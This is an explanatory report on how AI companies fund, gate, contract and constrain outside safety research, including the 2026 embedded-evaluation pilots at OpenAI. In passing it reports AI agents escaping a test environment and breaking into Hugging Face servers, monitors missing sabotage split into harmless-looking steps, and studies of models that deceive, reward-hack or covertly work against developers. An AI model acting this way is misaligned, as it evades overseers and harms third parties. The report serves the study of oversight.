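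Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund in 2023 with several philanthropic donors, and it has raised just over $10 million. The Meridian Institute, a separate organisation, ran the fund until 2025, when Meridian announced its closure and the Frontier Model Forum, the four companies' industry body, took over. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* (2025) lists 11 recipients, four of them universities, who were chosen from over 100 proposals and share more than $5 million. The calls for proposals covered biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents, and synthetic content such as deepfakes, although none of the 11 project titles mentions synthetic content. The announcement sets out no conditions on publishing. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on "narrowly-scoped" projects that address urgent bottlenecks (Frontier Model Forum,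 *AI Safety Fund*).

The sums offered for each topic therefore reveal more than the list of eligible topics. OpenAI welcomes proposals on AI's effects on society and offers $1,000 in credits for them, while the average grant in the Fund's second round was over $450,000, much of it for work on biological and cyber attacks. Strauss and colleagues complain that AI companies' risk disclosures deal almost entirely with malicious users and ignore harm from ordinary commercial use. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* uses the term "industrial distraction" for a company's habit of funding real and even important research that points to causes of harm other than its product. Gun lobbies, for example, have emphasised mental health.

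The grants fit that description only in part. An attack with an engineered virus could kill a great many people, so a funder with no product to protect might choose the same topic. Some of the Fund's donors are also charities, and several of its grants concern the models' own behaviour, including one to Apollo Research for monitors that detect AI agents scheming against their users. The companies' money clearly favours some hazards over others, but a list of grants doesn't show their motives.

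### Permission to use a less restricted model

Since 2026 some researchers have also needed permission to use a model's full capabilities. On 9 November Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 is open to everyone and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations with beneficial uses in cybersecurity or biomedical research may apply for the less restricted Claude Mythos 5.2. OpenAI's *Life science research special access program* describes a comparable scheme for selected life science institutions that have service agreements with the company.

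Universities can apply for the security route, and individual researchers can apply for its lowest tier, which covers defensive work such as analysing malicious software. The next tier allows users to develop attacks. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists the evidence that companies' own attack-testing teams, commercial testing firms and government teams must provide for this tier, but it has no separate category for university laboratories. Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It also keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default to monitor safety, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

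These restrictions have an obvious justification, since the same abilities would help a criminal. But the programmes are for people who want to use the model on security or biology problems, not for people who want to study the model itself. A researcher might want to know how often Fable's safeguards wrongly block harmless medical questions. The natural method is to ask Fable and Mythos the same questions and compare the answers, but this is neither security work nor quite biomedical research.

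### How a call for proposals sets the topic

A call for proposals can draw academics to a question that few of them were asking. In December 2023 OpenAI, with support from the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, announced $10 million in Superalignment Fast Grants for work on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Academic laboratories, nonprofits and individuals could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million, and graduate students for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000. OpenAI listed the research directions it wanted to fund, including interpretability, scalable oversight (using AI to help people check the work of other AI) and weak-to-strong generalisation.

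Weak-to-strong generalization was OpenAI's own way of framing the problem. Researchers train a strong model on a weaker model's answers and test whether it outperforms the weaker one, much as a highly capable AI might have to learn from less capable humans. OpenAI published its first paper on the method the day it announced the grants. It also encouraged people who had never worked on alignment to apply, so the call was an explicit attempt to bring new people to the topic as well as a way of selecting among those already working on it. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, within months of the application deadline, so some grant holders were presumably still working on the team's questions afterward.

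Amazon and the National Science Foundation (NSF) began the Fairness in AI programme in 2019, and each agreed to pay half the cost over three years. NSF selected the projects through its usual peer review, without Amazon's involvement. The topics included transparency, explanations of automated decisions, and ways of detecting and reducing bias.

In *Don't let industry write the rules for AI*, published in *Nature* in May 2019, Harvard law professor Yochai Benkler argued that a university gives up its central role when it takes a company's money to study the moral and political consequences of that company's core business. He thought public research should be a counterweight to industry-funded research, and that the National Science Foundation was weakening it by lending its good name to Amazon for a sum that was trivial to the company. He acknowledged that there was peer review, but argued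 that Amazon still had the contractual, technical and organisational means to promote the projects that suited it.

NSF addressed this concern in the programme's rules, which gave Amazon no say over who got the money. Amazon argued that it had to work closely with academics to make its systems fair. Amazon was also not steering researchers away from an embarrassing subject. Two months before the programme began, outside researchers had reported that the company's face-analysis software made far more errors on dark-skinned women than on light-skinned men.

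These replies address favouritism in choosing projects, but not the choice of topic. Fairness research studies how to make automated decisions less biased, so a call for it is unlikely to attract many proposals about whether police forces should buy face recognition at all. Amazon's $10 million also came with $10 million of public money for the same topic. Whether this diverted public money from other topics depends on what NSF would otherwise have funded. If NSF would have spent its half on fairness anyway, Amazon's contribution doubled the budget.

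### Terms of use

Researchers who don't need a company's money still have to accept its terms of use, and safety testing often resembles the behaviour those terms forbid. For example, to find out whether a chatbot would help a stalker, a researcher has to ask it for the kind of help a stalker would want, and an automated monitor has access only to the request, not to the reason for it.

Such terms also bind the researchers in OpenAI's access programme. OpenAI's FAQ covers what to do if you think your research got your account banned, which suggests that this happens. Researchers can appeal through the help centre after the suspension, and OpenAI decides the appeal. A legal safe harbour for good-faith testing would change that. For now, a doctoral student whose thesis depends on one account has good reason to choose an experiment less likely to get it banned.

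Some companies have acted against people who were testing their products. After releasing its o1 model in September 2024, OpenAI e-mailed warnings to users who had tried to make the model reveal its raw reasoning, which the company kept hidden. One recipient was Marco Figueroa, who ran programmes at Mozilla that reward people for finding flaws in AI systems. The image company Midjourney banned the film artist Reid Southen after he showed that its software would reproduce scenes from well-known films, and banned him again when he opened a new account. Southen and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reported the bans in *IEEE Spectrum* in January 2024. Two incidents are too few to show how often companies do this. Such actions probably have a larger effect by discouraging other tests, but tests that nobody runs are very hard to count.

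Access that depends on a company's goodwill can also end for everyone at once, as happened in social media research. Most platforms gave researchers extensive data through their APIs in the mid-2010s, according to *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, but Twitter ended free access in 2023, and studies that relied on it had to pay or stop.

### How far open models help

Open models remove most of these obstacles. A researcher can fine-tune them, read their full reasoning, record their internal activity and try to make them misbehave on her own computers, where no company can see her prompts or close her account. Her downloaded copy doesn't change, so others can repeat the experiment after the developer has moved on to newer models. The licence may rule out some uses, but she doesn't have to describe her project to anyone before starting.

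Even researchers with company backing, such as Anthropic's fellows, rely on open models. Some fellows built a tool that traces the internal steps a model takes to reach an answer, and Anthropic says outsiders can now use the tool on supported models. A company can thus widen the range of questions outsiders can ask without opening its own models.

Researchers who use open-weight models still face limits. Large models need expensive hardware, which is one argument for public compute. Most developers who release weights don't release the training data, though a few do, such as the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI with its OLMo models. A fault found in an open model may also be absent from a closed one that a different company trained and equipped with its own filters, so the finding is a reason to test the closed product but can't replace that test.

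In the flattery example, an open model would let the researcher measure whether the internal signs of flattery grow stronger over six months of conversation, but she would still have to invent the user. She would also still depend on companies, because they released most of the large open models, and a company that released its last model openly may keep the next one private.

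## What can a company stop its research partners from publishing?

Researchers can publish whatever they find in an open model they download, but they usually have to sign a contract to test a company's model before its release or to read reasoning that the company hides from its customers. Companies seldom publish these contracts, but OpenAI released excerpts from its agreements with outside testers in November 2025. Two of the groups it has since invited to work inside the company have described their terms in some detail.

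### The clauses of a research contract

Suppose an academic working with a company tests a monitor, a program that watches AI agents for signs of sabotage. She finds that it misses 30% of attempts when the agent splits the sabotage into small, harmless-looking steps. Half a dozen clauses in the research agreement determine who else can learn of this result.

The confidentiality clause defines what the tester must keep secret. The definition in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) covers much more than what the company tells her. It includes her own results, the terms of the agreement, the outputs of any model that is not yet public, and anything she discovers by using such a model. The restrictions on outputs and discoveries depend on whether the model is public on the day she proposes to publish, so the company lifts them when it releases the model.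 Under another excerpt, the duty of secrecy ends after two years, except for trade secrets, which have no time limit.

The ownership clause determines who owns the results. In OpenAI's excerpt, the tester may use her results for research and academic publication. She either keeps that right or, if OpenAI owns the results, receives it back under a licence. In both cases, her use must be non-commercial, she must not disclose confidential information without permission, and OpenAI must approve the text in writing before she publishes it.

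Other clauses in the contract cover the paper itself. A review clause requires the researcher to send the company a draft some weeks before releasing it, which gives the company time to file a patent, fix a flaw the paper describes, correct mistakes or prepare a reply. A redaction clause lets the company remove particular passages, and an approval clause lets it block publication.

If a company delays a paper, readers eventually get the whole finding, though by then the company may have replaced the monitor. If it redacts the paper, readers may learn that the monitor has a serious weakness, but not how large it is or what triggers it. If it vetoes the paper, readers get nothing and probably never hear that anyone did the test. A delay without a deadline can amount to a veto, and OpenAI's excerpts set no date by which the company has to answer.

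A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to criticise the company. It is more common in severance agreements than in research contracts. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign one, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after Vox reported it. Software licences sometimes contain a similar clause. Oracle's forbade customers to publish speed tests of its database without permission. Engineers call this the DeWitt clause, after the Wisconsin professor whose tests had embarrassed the company. OpenAI's excerpts contain no such clause. In a safety contract, a non-disparagement clause would be worse than redaction, because the researcher could not call the monitor poor in an interview even after the company had approved her paper.

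Universities normally let a company delay a paper and remove its own secrets from it, but not veto it. The US National Institutes of Health has advised them that 30 to 60 days is a reasonable delay for filing a patent. *Academic Medical Centers' Standards for Clinical-Trial Agreements with Industry* (Mello, Clarridge and Studdert, 2005) reports which clauses the administrators who negotiate clinical-trial contracts at 107 US medical schools would approve. More than 85% would not let a sponsor revise the manuscript or decide whether the results are published. But half would let the sponsor write the draft, so these schools protect the decision to publish better than the text.

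American universities also have a legal reason to refuse a veto. Their research is exempt from US export controls largely because researchers are free to publish it. A sponsor can check a paper for its own secrets without affecting this exemption, but a general right to approve publication can end it. The university might then need a government licence before a foreign student could work with controlled technology on the project.

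By these standards, the approval clause in OpenAI's first excerpt is unusually strict. Another excerpt is closer to academic practice because it lets researchers publish results from a generally available version of OpenAI's technology without written approval. Many outside testers are small nonprofits or firms, and the stricter contract calls the tester a "Supplier". Such groups often lack a contracts office like the one that protects professors by rejecting approval clauses from every sponsor.

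OpenAI describes its review as a check for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and lists reports that METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular published after such a review. It also offers to pay all its outside testers, though it notes that some decline, and never makes payment depend on the results. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* confirms that METR takes no money for its risk assessments, though companies supply access and tokens. This suggests that OpenAI uses its power of approval with some restraint. But the published clause doesn't limit the grounds on which OpenAI can refuse, so a tester who signs it relies on OpenAI continuing to show restraint.

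### When some of the authors work for the company

Even when the contract gives academics generous publication rights, a joint paper can stall because the company can tell its own employees not to publish. The university's contracts office has no say in this. A professor may first learn of the delay when her co-author at the company writes that the paper is "still in review".

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, from interviews with seven current and former research scientists, that Google DeepMind had made publishing harder. Papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic had to wait six months, and researchers had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth releasing. The scientists said the company was most reluctant to share ideas that competitors could use and results that made its Gemini models look bad beside others. One said it had stopped a paper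 showing that Gemini was less capable or less safe than rival models. Another said it had blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because it feared OpenAI would see it as hostile. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocks papers on security flaws, and said it publishes them after giving the affected company time to fix the flaws.

These are anonymous accounts of a few papers, and DeepMind still publishes a great deal. If the accounts are right, the rules affect safety comparisons in particular. DeepMind might delay a paper that ranks Gemini's safety below a competitor's because the result is unwelcome, in addition to delaying papers on new training methods because they are valuable. A doctoral student who needs to publish a chapter within the year has reason to avoid both kinds of paper.

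University researchers can sometimes publish a joint paper even when the company objects. In 2020 Google told Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the Google employees' names. The company said that the paper ignored relevant research and had been submitted without enough time for review. Gebru objected and then lost her job (she says Google fired her, while Google says it accepted her resignation). The paper came out in March 2021 with her name on it, along with those of Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major of the University of Washington. It reviewed existing literature and needed nothing that only Google had, whereas a study of Gemini's usage logs could hardly have been published without the company's cooperation.

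### The FrontierMath contract

A confidentiality clause can also hide a company's involvement. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a benchmark of original mathematics problems that more than 60 mathematicians helped write. Epoch AI kept most of the problems private so that companies could not train their models on the answers. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, while earlier models had solved about 2%. Epoch AI did not acknowledge OpenAI's support in its paper until after this announcement, and some of the mathematicians had not known about the support.

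The following month, Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, wrote that OpenAI could see much of the benchmark and that the contract had specifically prevented the group from disclosing who had paid for it. The restriction applied until around the launch of o3. He called the lack of transparency a mistake and said the group should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* (2025), Epoch AI added that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems. OpenAI had the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to 50 that Epoch AI was holding back. OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on this material.

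Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke this promise, and according to Epoch AI, the contract restricted what Epoch AI could say about the funding rather than the results. The restriction still affected how people read the results. When OpenAI reported a striking score on a test that it had paid for and could look at, readers had believed for several weeks that the test was independent of any AI company. Epoch AI could have disclosed the tie in one sentence without revealing any of the test's problems.

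The case also involves a secret worth protecting, the test problems. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) uses the term "mutual privacy problem" for cases in which each side of an outside evaluation needs information that the other wants to keep private. With a private benchmark, for example, the evaluator needs access to the model and the company may want to see the questions, but a company that has the questions could train on them.

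### The pilots of November 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to the accident by promising independent evaluators much closer, "employee-like access". Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) made the case for such access. Outsiders had often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release, whereas the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development.

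OpenAI had meanwhile published its own principles for such work. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that companies would get time before publication to fix what assessors find and could request redactions. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with four groups. Three evaluate AI models, and the fourth, Goodfire, specialises in interpretability.

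| Group | What it assesses | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended) | A report under its own editorial control, with redactions and nothing on internal-only models |
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Two reports, with redactions |
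| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward | Findings, after OpenAI has removed confidential information |
| Goodfire | The model's internal activity, to help monitor and debug training | Lessons from the work as it goes on, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is the fullest public account of such terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff can use a handful of models, including at least one normally limited to OpenAI employees. They can read the models' raw reasoning, selected internal tests and many transcripts from earlier runs. OpenAI pays for computing, equipment and desks, but Transluce and its staff take no fee. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest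 problems.

Transluce keeps editorial control of its report. OpenAI sees it before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Disputes go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, and then to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee also receives the unredacted findings. It belongs to the organisation under assessment, although Transluce describes it as independent, and the published terms provide no appeal to anyone outside that organisation.

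The other restriction bars Transluce, with no exceptions, from publishing results on internal-only models. If an unreleased model deceives its testers and the released ones don't, OpenAI and the committee will know, but the public report will describe only the released models. The rule therefore excludes much of the stage at which Apollo Research argues the Hugging Face problem began. The rule does have a rationale, because competitors could learn from a report on an unreleased model what is coming and how good it is.

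Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research considers "meta-transparency" essential, meaning that it can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. According to the details quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo Research can then tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions.

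A separate rule covers what employees say. Apollo Research can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo Research can establish it some other way. Suppose an engineer mentions that the team switched off a monitor for a week. If the logs show the gap, Apollo Research can report it. If Apollo Research can't access the logs, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm what the engineer said. If OpenAI declines, Apollo Research can report only that OpenAI declined and how this limits its own conclusions.

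Transluce has similar rights. It will publish which access it requested, what OpenAI approved or refused, and how that affected its conclusions, and it can report that redactions had a meaningful effect. Both groups will therefore be able to tell readers that something is missing and roughly how much it matters. This is a considerable improvement on the 2025 approval clause, which let OpenAI stop a paper without giving a reason. Because the terms were confidential, the tester might have been unable to explain why the paper didn't appear.

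METR divided control differently for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Companies shared their most capable internal models and a good deal of private information. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. Companies could therefore keep their non-public information out of the public report, but METR decided what to conclude from it. This separation is imperfect because readers can easily dismiss a conclusion when they can't see the evidence for it.

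Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's pilot looks much like contract work for OpenAI, because OpenAI's researchers will use the findings to improve the company's models. That may well make the models safer, but the pilot gives the public less of an independent check than the others do. Its published plan includes nothing comparable to Apollo Research's two reports.

The prospect of future access may influence these groups as much as any contract clause. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the terms of the broader access it would involve. Transluce will therefore be negotiating the second project while it finishes its first report. Even a scrupulous evaluator may hesitate to dispute a redaction in that position.

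### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Many safety researchers thought the pilots fell far short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research's assessors can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive.

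Von Arx cares about this because employees tell outsiders what the outsiders have missed. An assessor can ask for a document only if she knows or suspects that it exists. A nervous engineer who wants to point her to the right file presumably doesn't want his employer to hear of it first.

Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on embedded assessment, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Transluce agrees that its staff will see information that outside evaluators have not generally had, but says this is not "employee-like" access. Assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list and can request a formal statement about what they have learned informally. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Mowshowitz concludes that people should be glad of the pilots,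 which nobody forced on OpenAI, but should also say that the pilots don't keep Altman's promise.

In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo Research's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). The announcement had mentioned several models, their training data, and the systems that monitor them. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said this mischaracterised the initial access OpenAI had intended to give, and that OpenAI was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions during ongoing talks. Nightingale judged the access insufficient to assess the claims Apollo Research was supposed to test. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that Apollo Research had already said the terms did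 not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

On 5 December the two sides were still negotiating, so Apollo Research may yet get more access. The dispute shows that a company can limit a report by restricting what the assessors see, without changing its text. If they see only one part of one model's training, their report won't settle whether OpenAI's models work against their developers. The right to talk about such limits has some value, since outsiders learned of the dispute within weeks of the announcement. But Chen's response suggests that using this right can strain the relationship on which further access depends.

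### The dismissals of October 2026

The rule about conversations with employees came after OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in early October. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said the company told him he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that an investigation found the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

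Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their version in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies. They write that the investigation had no precedent, that OpenAI was still developing its policies, and that Korbak made every effort to follow them as they stood. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring, and they say he consulted his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang had permission to use an executive's e-mail for recruiting. According to the letter, she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. The three also deny leaking a story about new model designs to the press.

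They and OpenAI disagree largely about whether the rules were clear. OpenAI has published neither the policies nor the findings of its investigation, so outsiders can't tell who is right. The three people's work on safety doesn't prove that OpenAI dismissed them for it, although Balesni believes the company put its corporate interests first.

Whichever account is right, the dismissals probably made other employees more careful. An engineer who has seen a colleague fired over conversations with METR will want to know exactly what he may tell METR. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to clarify this, and the attestation procedure and the list of approved employees partly do. They also worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to end its work with METR or cut back on outside assessors. OpenAI still works with METR, which is one of the four groups in the pilots. Korbak nevertheless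 wrote on X that OpenAI wanted to quietly walk back Altman's promise, NPR reported.

### Good reasons for review, and the trouble with checking them

Companies have good reasons for most of what they want to keep out of papers. Publishing a jailbreak that still works would immediately help criminals, which is why security researchers usually give a product's maker time to fix a flaw before they publish it. Transcripts can contain users' private medical or financial information. A test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen may produce instructions that are too dangerous to publish. Companies also have trade secrets, and they wouldn't let outside researchers in if they expected to lose them. Company review can also improve a paper, since engineers may notice that the researcher tested an outdated version of the monitor.

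A sentence that could help an attacker would often embarrass the company too. In the monitor example, the company asks the researcher to remove the finding that the monitor misses sabotage carried out in small steps. It argues, correctly, that an attacker could use this. But the company also avoids a headline about a monitor that misses 30% of attempts. A company that cared only about security would make the same request as one that cared only about its reputation, so readers can't infer the motive from the omission.

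Apollo Research's protection against redaction of unfavourable findings is therefore weaker than it looks. The terms let OpenAI redact non-public information, and almost every fact about an internal system is non-public, so OpenAI could remove an embarrassing finding without giving embarrassment as the reason. The assessors have seen the passage and can judge whether the stated reason is genuine. They can appeal and warn readers that the redaction matters, but they can't show readers why they think so without publishing what they agreed to leave out.

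A pattern across many papers would be more informative than any single deletion. Security would be a plausible explanation if a company removed details at the same rate from reassuring and alarming findings. Suspicion would be reasonable if the company removed them more often from alarming findings, although these are also more likely to contain something an attacker could use. No AI company has published how many papers it has delayed, edited or stopped.

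### What other sciences have measured

Researchers in the life sciences and medicine have tried to measure how often scientists delay or withhold results. *Withholding Research Results in Academic Life Science* (Blumenthal et al., 1997) surveyed 3,394 life scientists at the 50 US universities that received the most money from the National Institutes of Health, and 2,167 replied. About 20% of respondents had delayed publishing results by more than six months at least once in the previous three years, and about 9% had refused to share results with other university scientists.

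Academics with industry research support had 1.34 times the odds of a long publication delay, after adjustment for other differences. That would raise a rate of 17% to about 22%. Academics who were commercialising their own research had 3.15 times the odds, so industry support made less difference than researchers' own business interests. Patents were the most common reason for delay, but 28% of those who had delayed a paper said they wanted to slow the spread of undesired results. That is roughly one in twenty of all respondents, and people probably under-report this motive.

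Scientists who take company money might have been more secretive to begin with. In *Delay and Secrecy*, Czarnitzki, Grimpe and Toole (2015) tried to account for this by using data on individual German academics to model both who obtains outside funding and what happens to disclosure afterwards. They still found strong evidence that industry sponsorship is associated with more delay and secrecy, though this result depends on how well they modelled who gets funded. In a related survey of 837 German scientists, Czarnitzki, Grimpe and Pellens found that those with industry funding were twice as likely to refuse requests for research materials or data.

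Industry-sponsored studies also tend to report more favourable results. The Cochrane review *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) combined 75 papers comparing drug and device studies with and without industry sponsorship. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, about 64 of 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies scored no worse on the usual checks of method, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who receives which treatment.

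So careless methods do not explain the difference. Drug companies may compare their drug with a weak dose of a competitor's, or leave disappointing trials unpublished. They may also pay for trials mainly when they already expect the drug to work, which would be a selection effect and no fault of the researchers. AI evaluations allow similar choices, such as which rival models to include and how hard to try to make each one misbehave. Nobody has measured whether the effect is as large in AI evaluations.

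Researchers can measure suppression directly in medicine because drug regulators keep their own records of trials. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) checked whether 74 trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had been published in journals. The FDA had judged 38 of them positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, 22 were unpublished, 11 were published in a way that made the results look positive, and only 3 were published as not positive. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, while the FDA had judged only 51% positive.

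Turner and colleagues could compare a complete list of trials with the published ones, so they didn't need to know the companies' motives. AI safety has no such list. The unredacted report that Transluce will give to OpenAI's board committee is a small start, because anyone with both versions can see which findings OpenAI removed. For now, only the committee, OpenAI and Transluce will have both.

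## Which safety problems do companies and universities publish on?

Strauss and colleagues made the fullest comparison of company and university papers. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and classed 1,178 of them as research on safety or reliability. Every paper had an author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington).

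Many papers have authors from several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues divided the credit by fractional authorship. For example, a ten-author paper with four authors at Anthropic, one at Stanford and five at institutions outside the sample adds 0.4 to the companies' total and 0.1 to the universities'. The remaining 0.5 is not counted. An author with two employers counts for only one of them. On this measure, the 1,178 safety papers count as 693, with 255 from companies and 438 from universities. Safety made up about one in six of the companies' papers and one in eight of the universities'.

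The companies' safety papers are mostly about alignment and testing, and the number on each has grown quickly. Universities do much more of the work on ethics and bias. Companies have published little on policy, AI agents, or the social effects of their products. Company papers on generative AI average 78 citations, against 22 for university papers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have more citations for safety research than any of the six universities.

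Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words related to eight high-risk subjects. Matching papers made up 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. The table shows the number of papers on each subject, the number per thousand generative AI papers, and the share of matching papers that counted as safety research.

| Subject | University papers | Company papers | Per 1,000 university papers | Per 1,000 company papers | Classed as safety |
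|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 15 | 6 | 26% |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 53 | 8 | 15 | 5 | 38% |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10 | 6 | 18% |
| Accuracy (hallucinations, coding errors) | 28 | 24 | 8 | 16 | 55% |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 16 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 38% |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 28% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 85% |
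| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 94% |

The raw counts exaggerate the difference between the two groups because the universities published 2.3 times as many papers overall. Companies wrote 8 papers on misinformation and universities wrote 53, but as a share of each group's papers, the companies' rate was about a third of the universities'. On persuasion and flattery, companies wrote 6 papers and universities wrote 16, so their rates were almost the same. On accuracy, the companies' rate was twice as high. The universities' lead comes entirely from medicine, misinformation and finance, and companies published at a slightly higher rate on the other five subjects combined. Neither group published anything on addiction to chatbots or on people forming relationships with them.

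### How far to trust these counts

The 4% and 6% are shares of all generative AI papers, most of which are not about safety. A paper about summarising hospital notes matches the search for medicine even if it doesn't consider harm to patients. Based on the last column of the table, only about two in five of the matching papers were safety research. Those safety papers make up roughly 16% of all safety papers from the two groups combined, so the neglect is less extreme than the 4% and 6% suggest.

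A language model sorted each safety paper into one of eight categories, using only its title and abstract. Several papers on flattery ended up under alignment. The definition of that category included the term "pre-deployment", so the finding that companies' alignment work is pre-deployment research is partly true by definition. Strauss and colleagues checked the testing papers separately with two other models and found that 15% to 35% dealt substantially with what happens after release. The proportion seems to have been similar for companies and universities.

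The sample also has gaps. Strauss and colleagues added papers and research posts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites but not from Meta's. Their data lack the roughly 13,000 citations of OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions. That is more citations than Anthropic's papers had in total, so one missing paper can greatly change the figures for a single company. The sample's six universities are all rich and American, so they can't represent universities in general. The count stops in March 2025, which is a long time ago in this field.

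A more basic limitation is that the table has no separate figure for joint papers, because fractional authorship splits each one between the company and university columns. The table also can't show whether company partners changed anyone's choice of topic.

### The companies' papers in 2024, and the gaps since

In an older review, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) read the titles and abstracts of papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They kept 80 that could help developers avoid large-scale accidents or misuse. This definition of safety is much narrower and leaves out bias and most post-deployment research.

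Of the 80 papers, 31 were about better ways of using human feedback in training and 19 about interpretability. Another 10 dealt with robustness (how a model copes with unusual inputs) and 9 with testing for dangerous abilities. The other 11 papers covered five topics:

- power-seeking (3)
- honesty (3)
- safety by design, meaning systems built to be safe from the start, for example with mathematical proofs (2)
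- unlearning, which removes dangerous abilities from a model (2)
- model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately make deceptive or otherwise misaligned so that they can study them (1)

Delaney and colleagues found no papers on the safety of several AI systems interacting, or on control, which means limiting the damage a model can do even if it works against its developer. (These are the corrected figures. A fault in their code had wrongly excluded some papers from an earlier version.)

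They also asked which topics companies had reason to take up later, based on reputation, regulation and whether the research would make products more useful. They predicted that model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design would progress slowly without outside money or effort.

Companies have since published on all the neglected topics. In March 2025 Anthropic described a model it had trained to pursue a hidden goal so that teams of researchers could practise finding it. In April 2025 Google DeepMind published a plan for the safety of very capable AI, which includes monitoring and access limits meant to work even if the model is misaligned. Researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich built a layer of software that stops instructions hidden in a web page from changing what an AI agent does. This counts as safety by design, although the guarantee covers only the software around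 the model. Late in 2025 another group at Google DeepMind wrote about the risks of many agents working together. The Hugging Face incident has since given OpenAI a strong reason to study those risks too.

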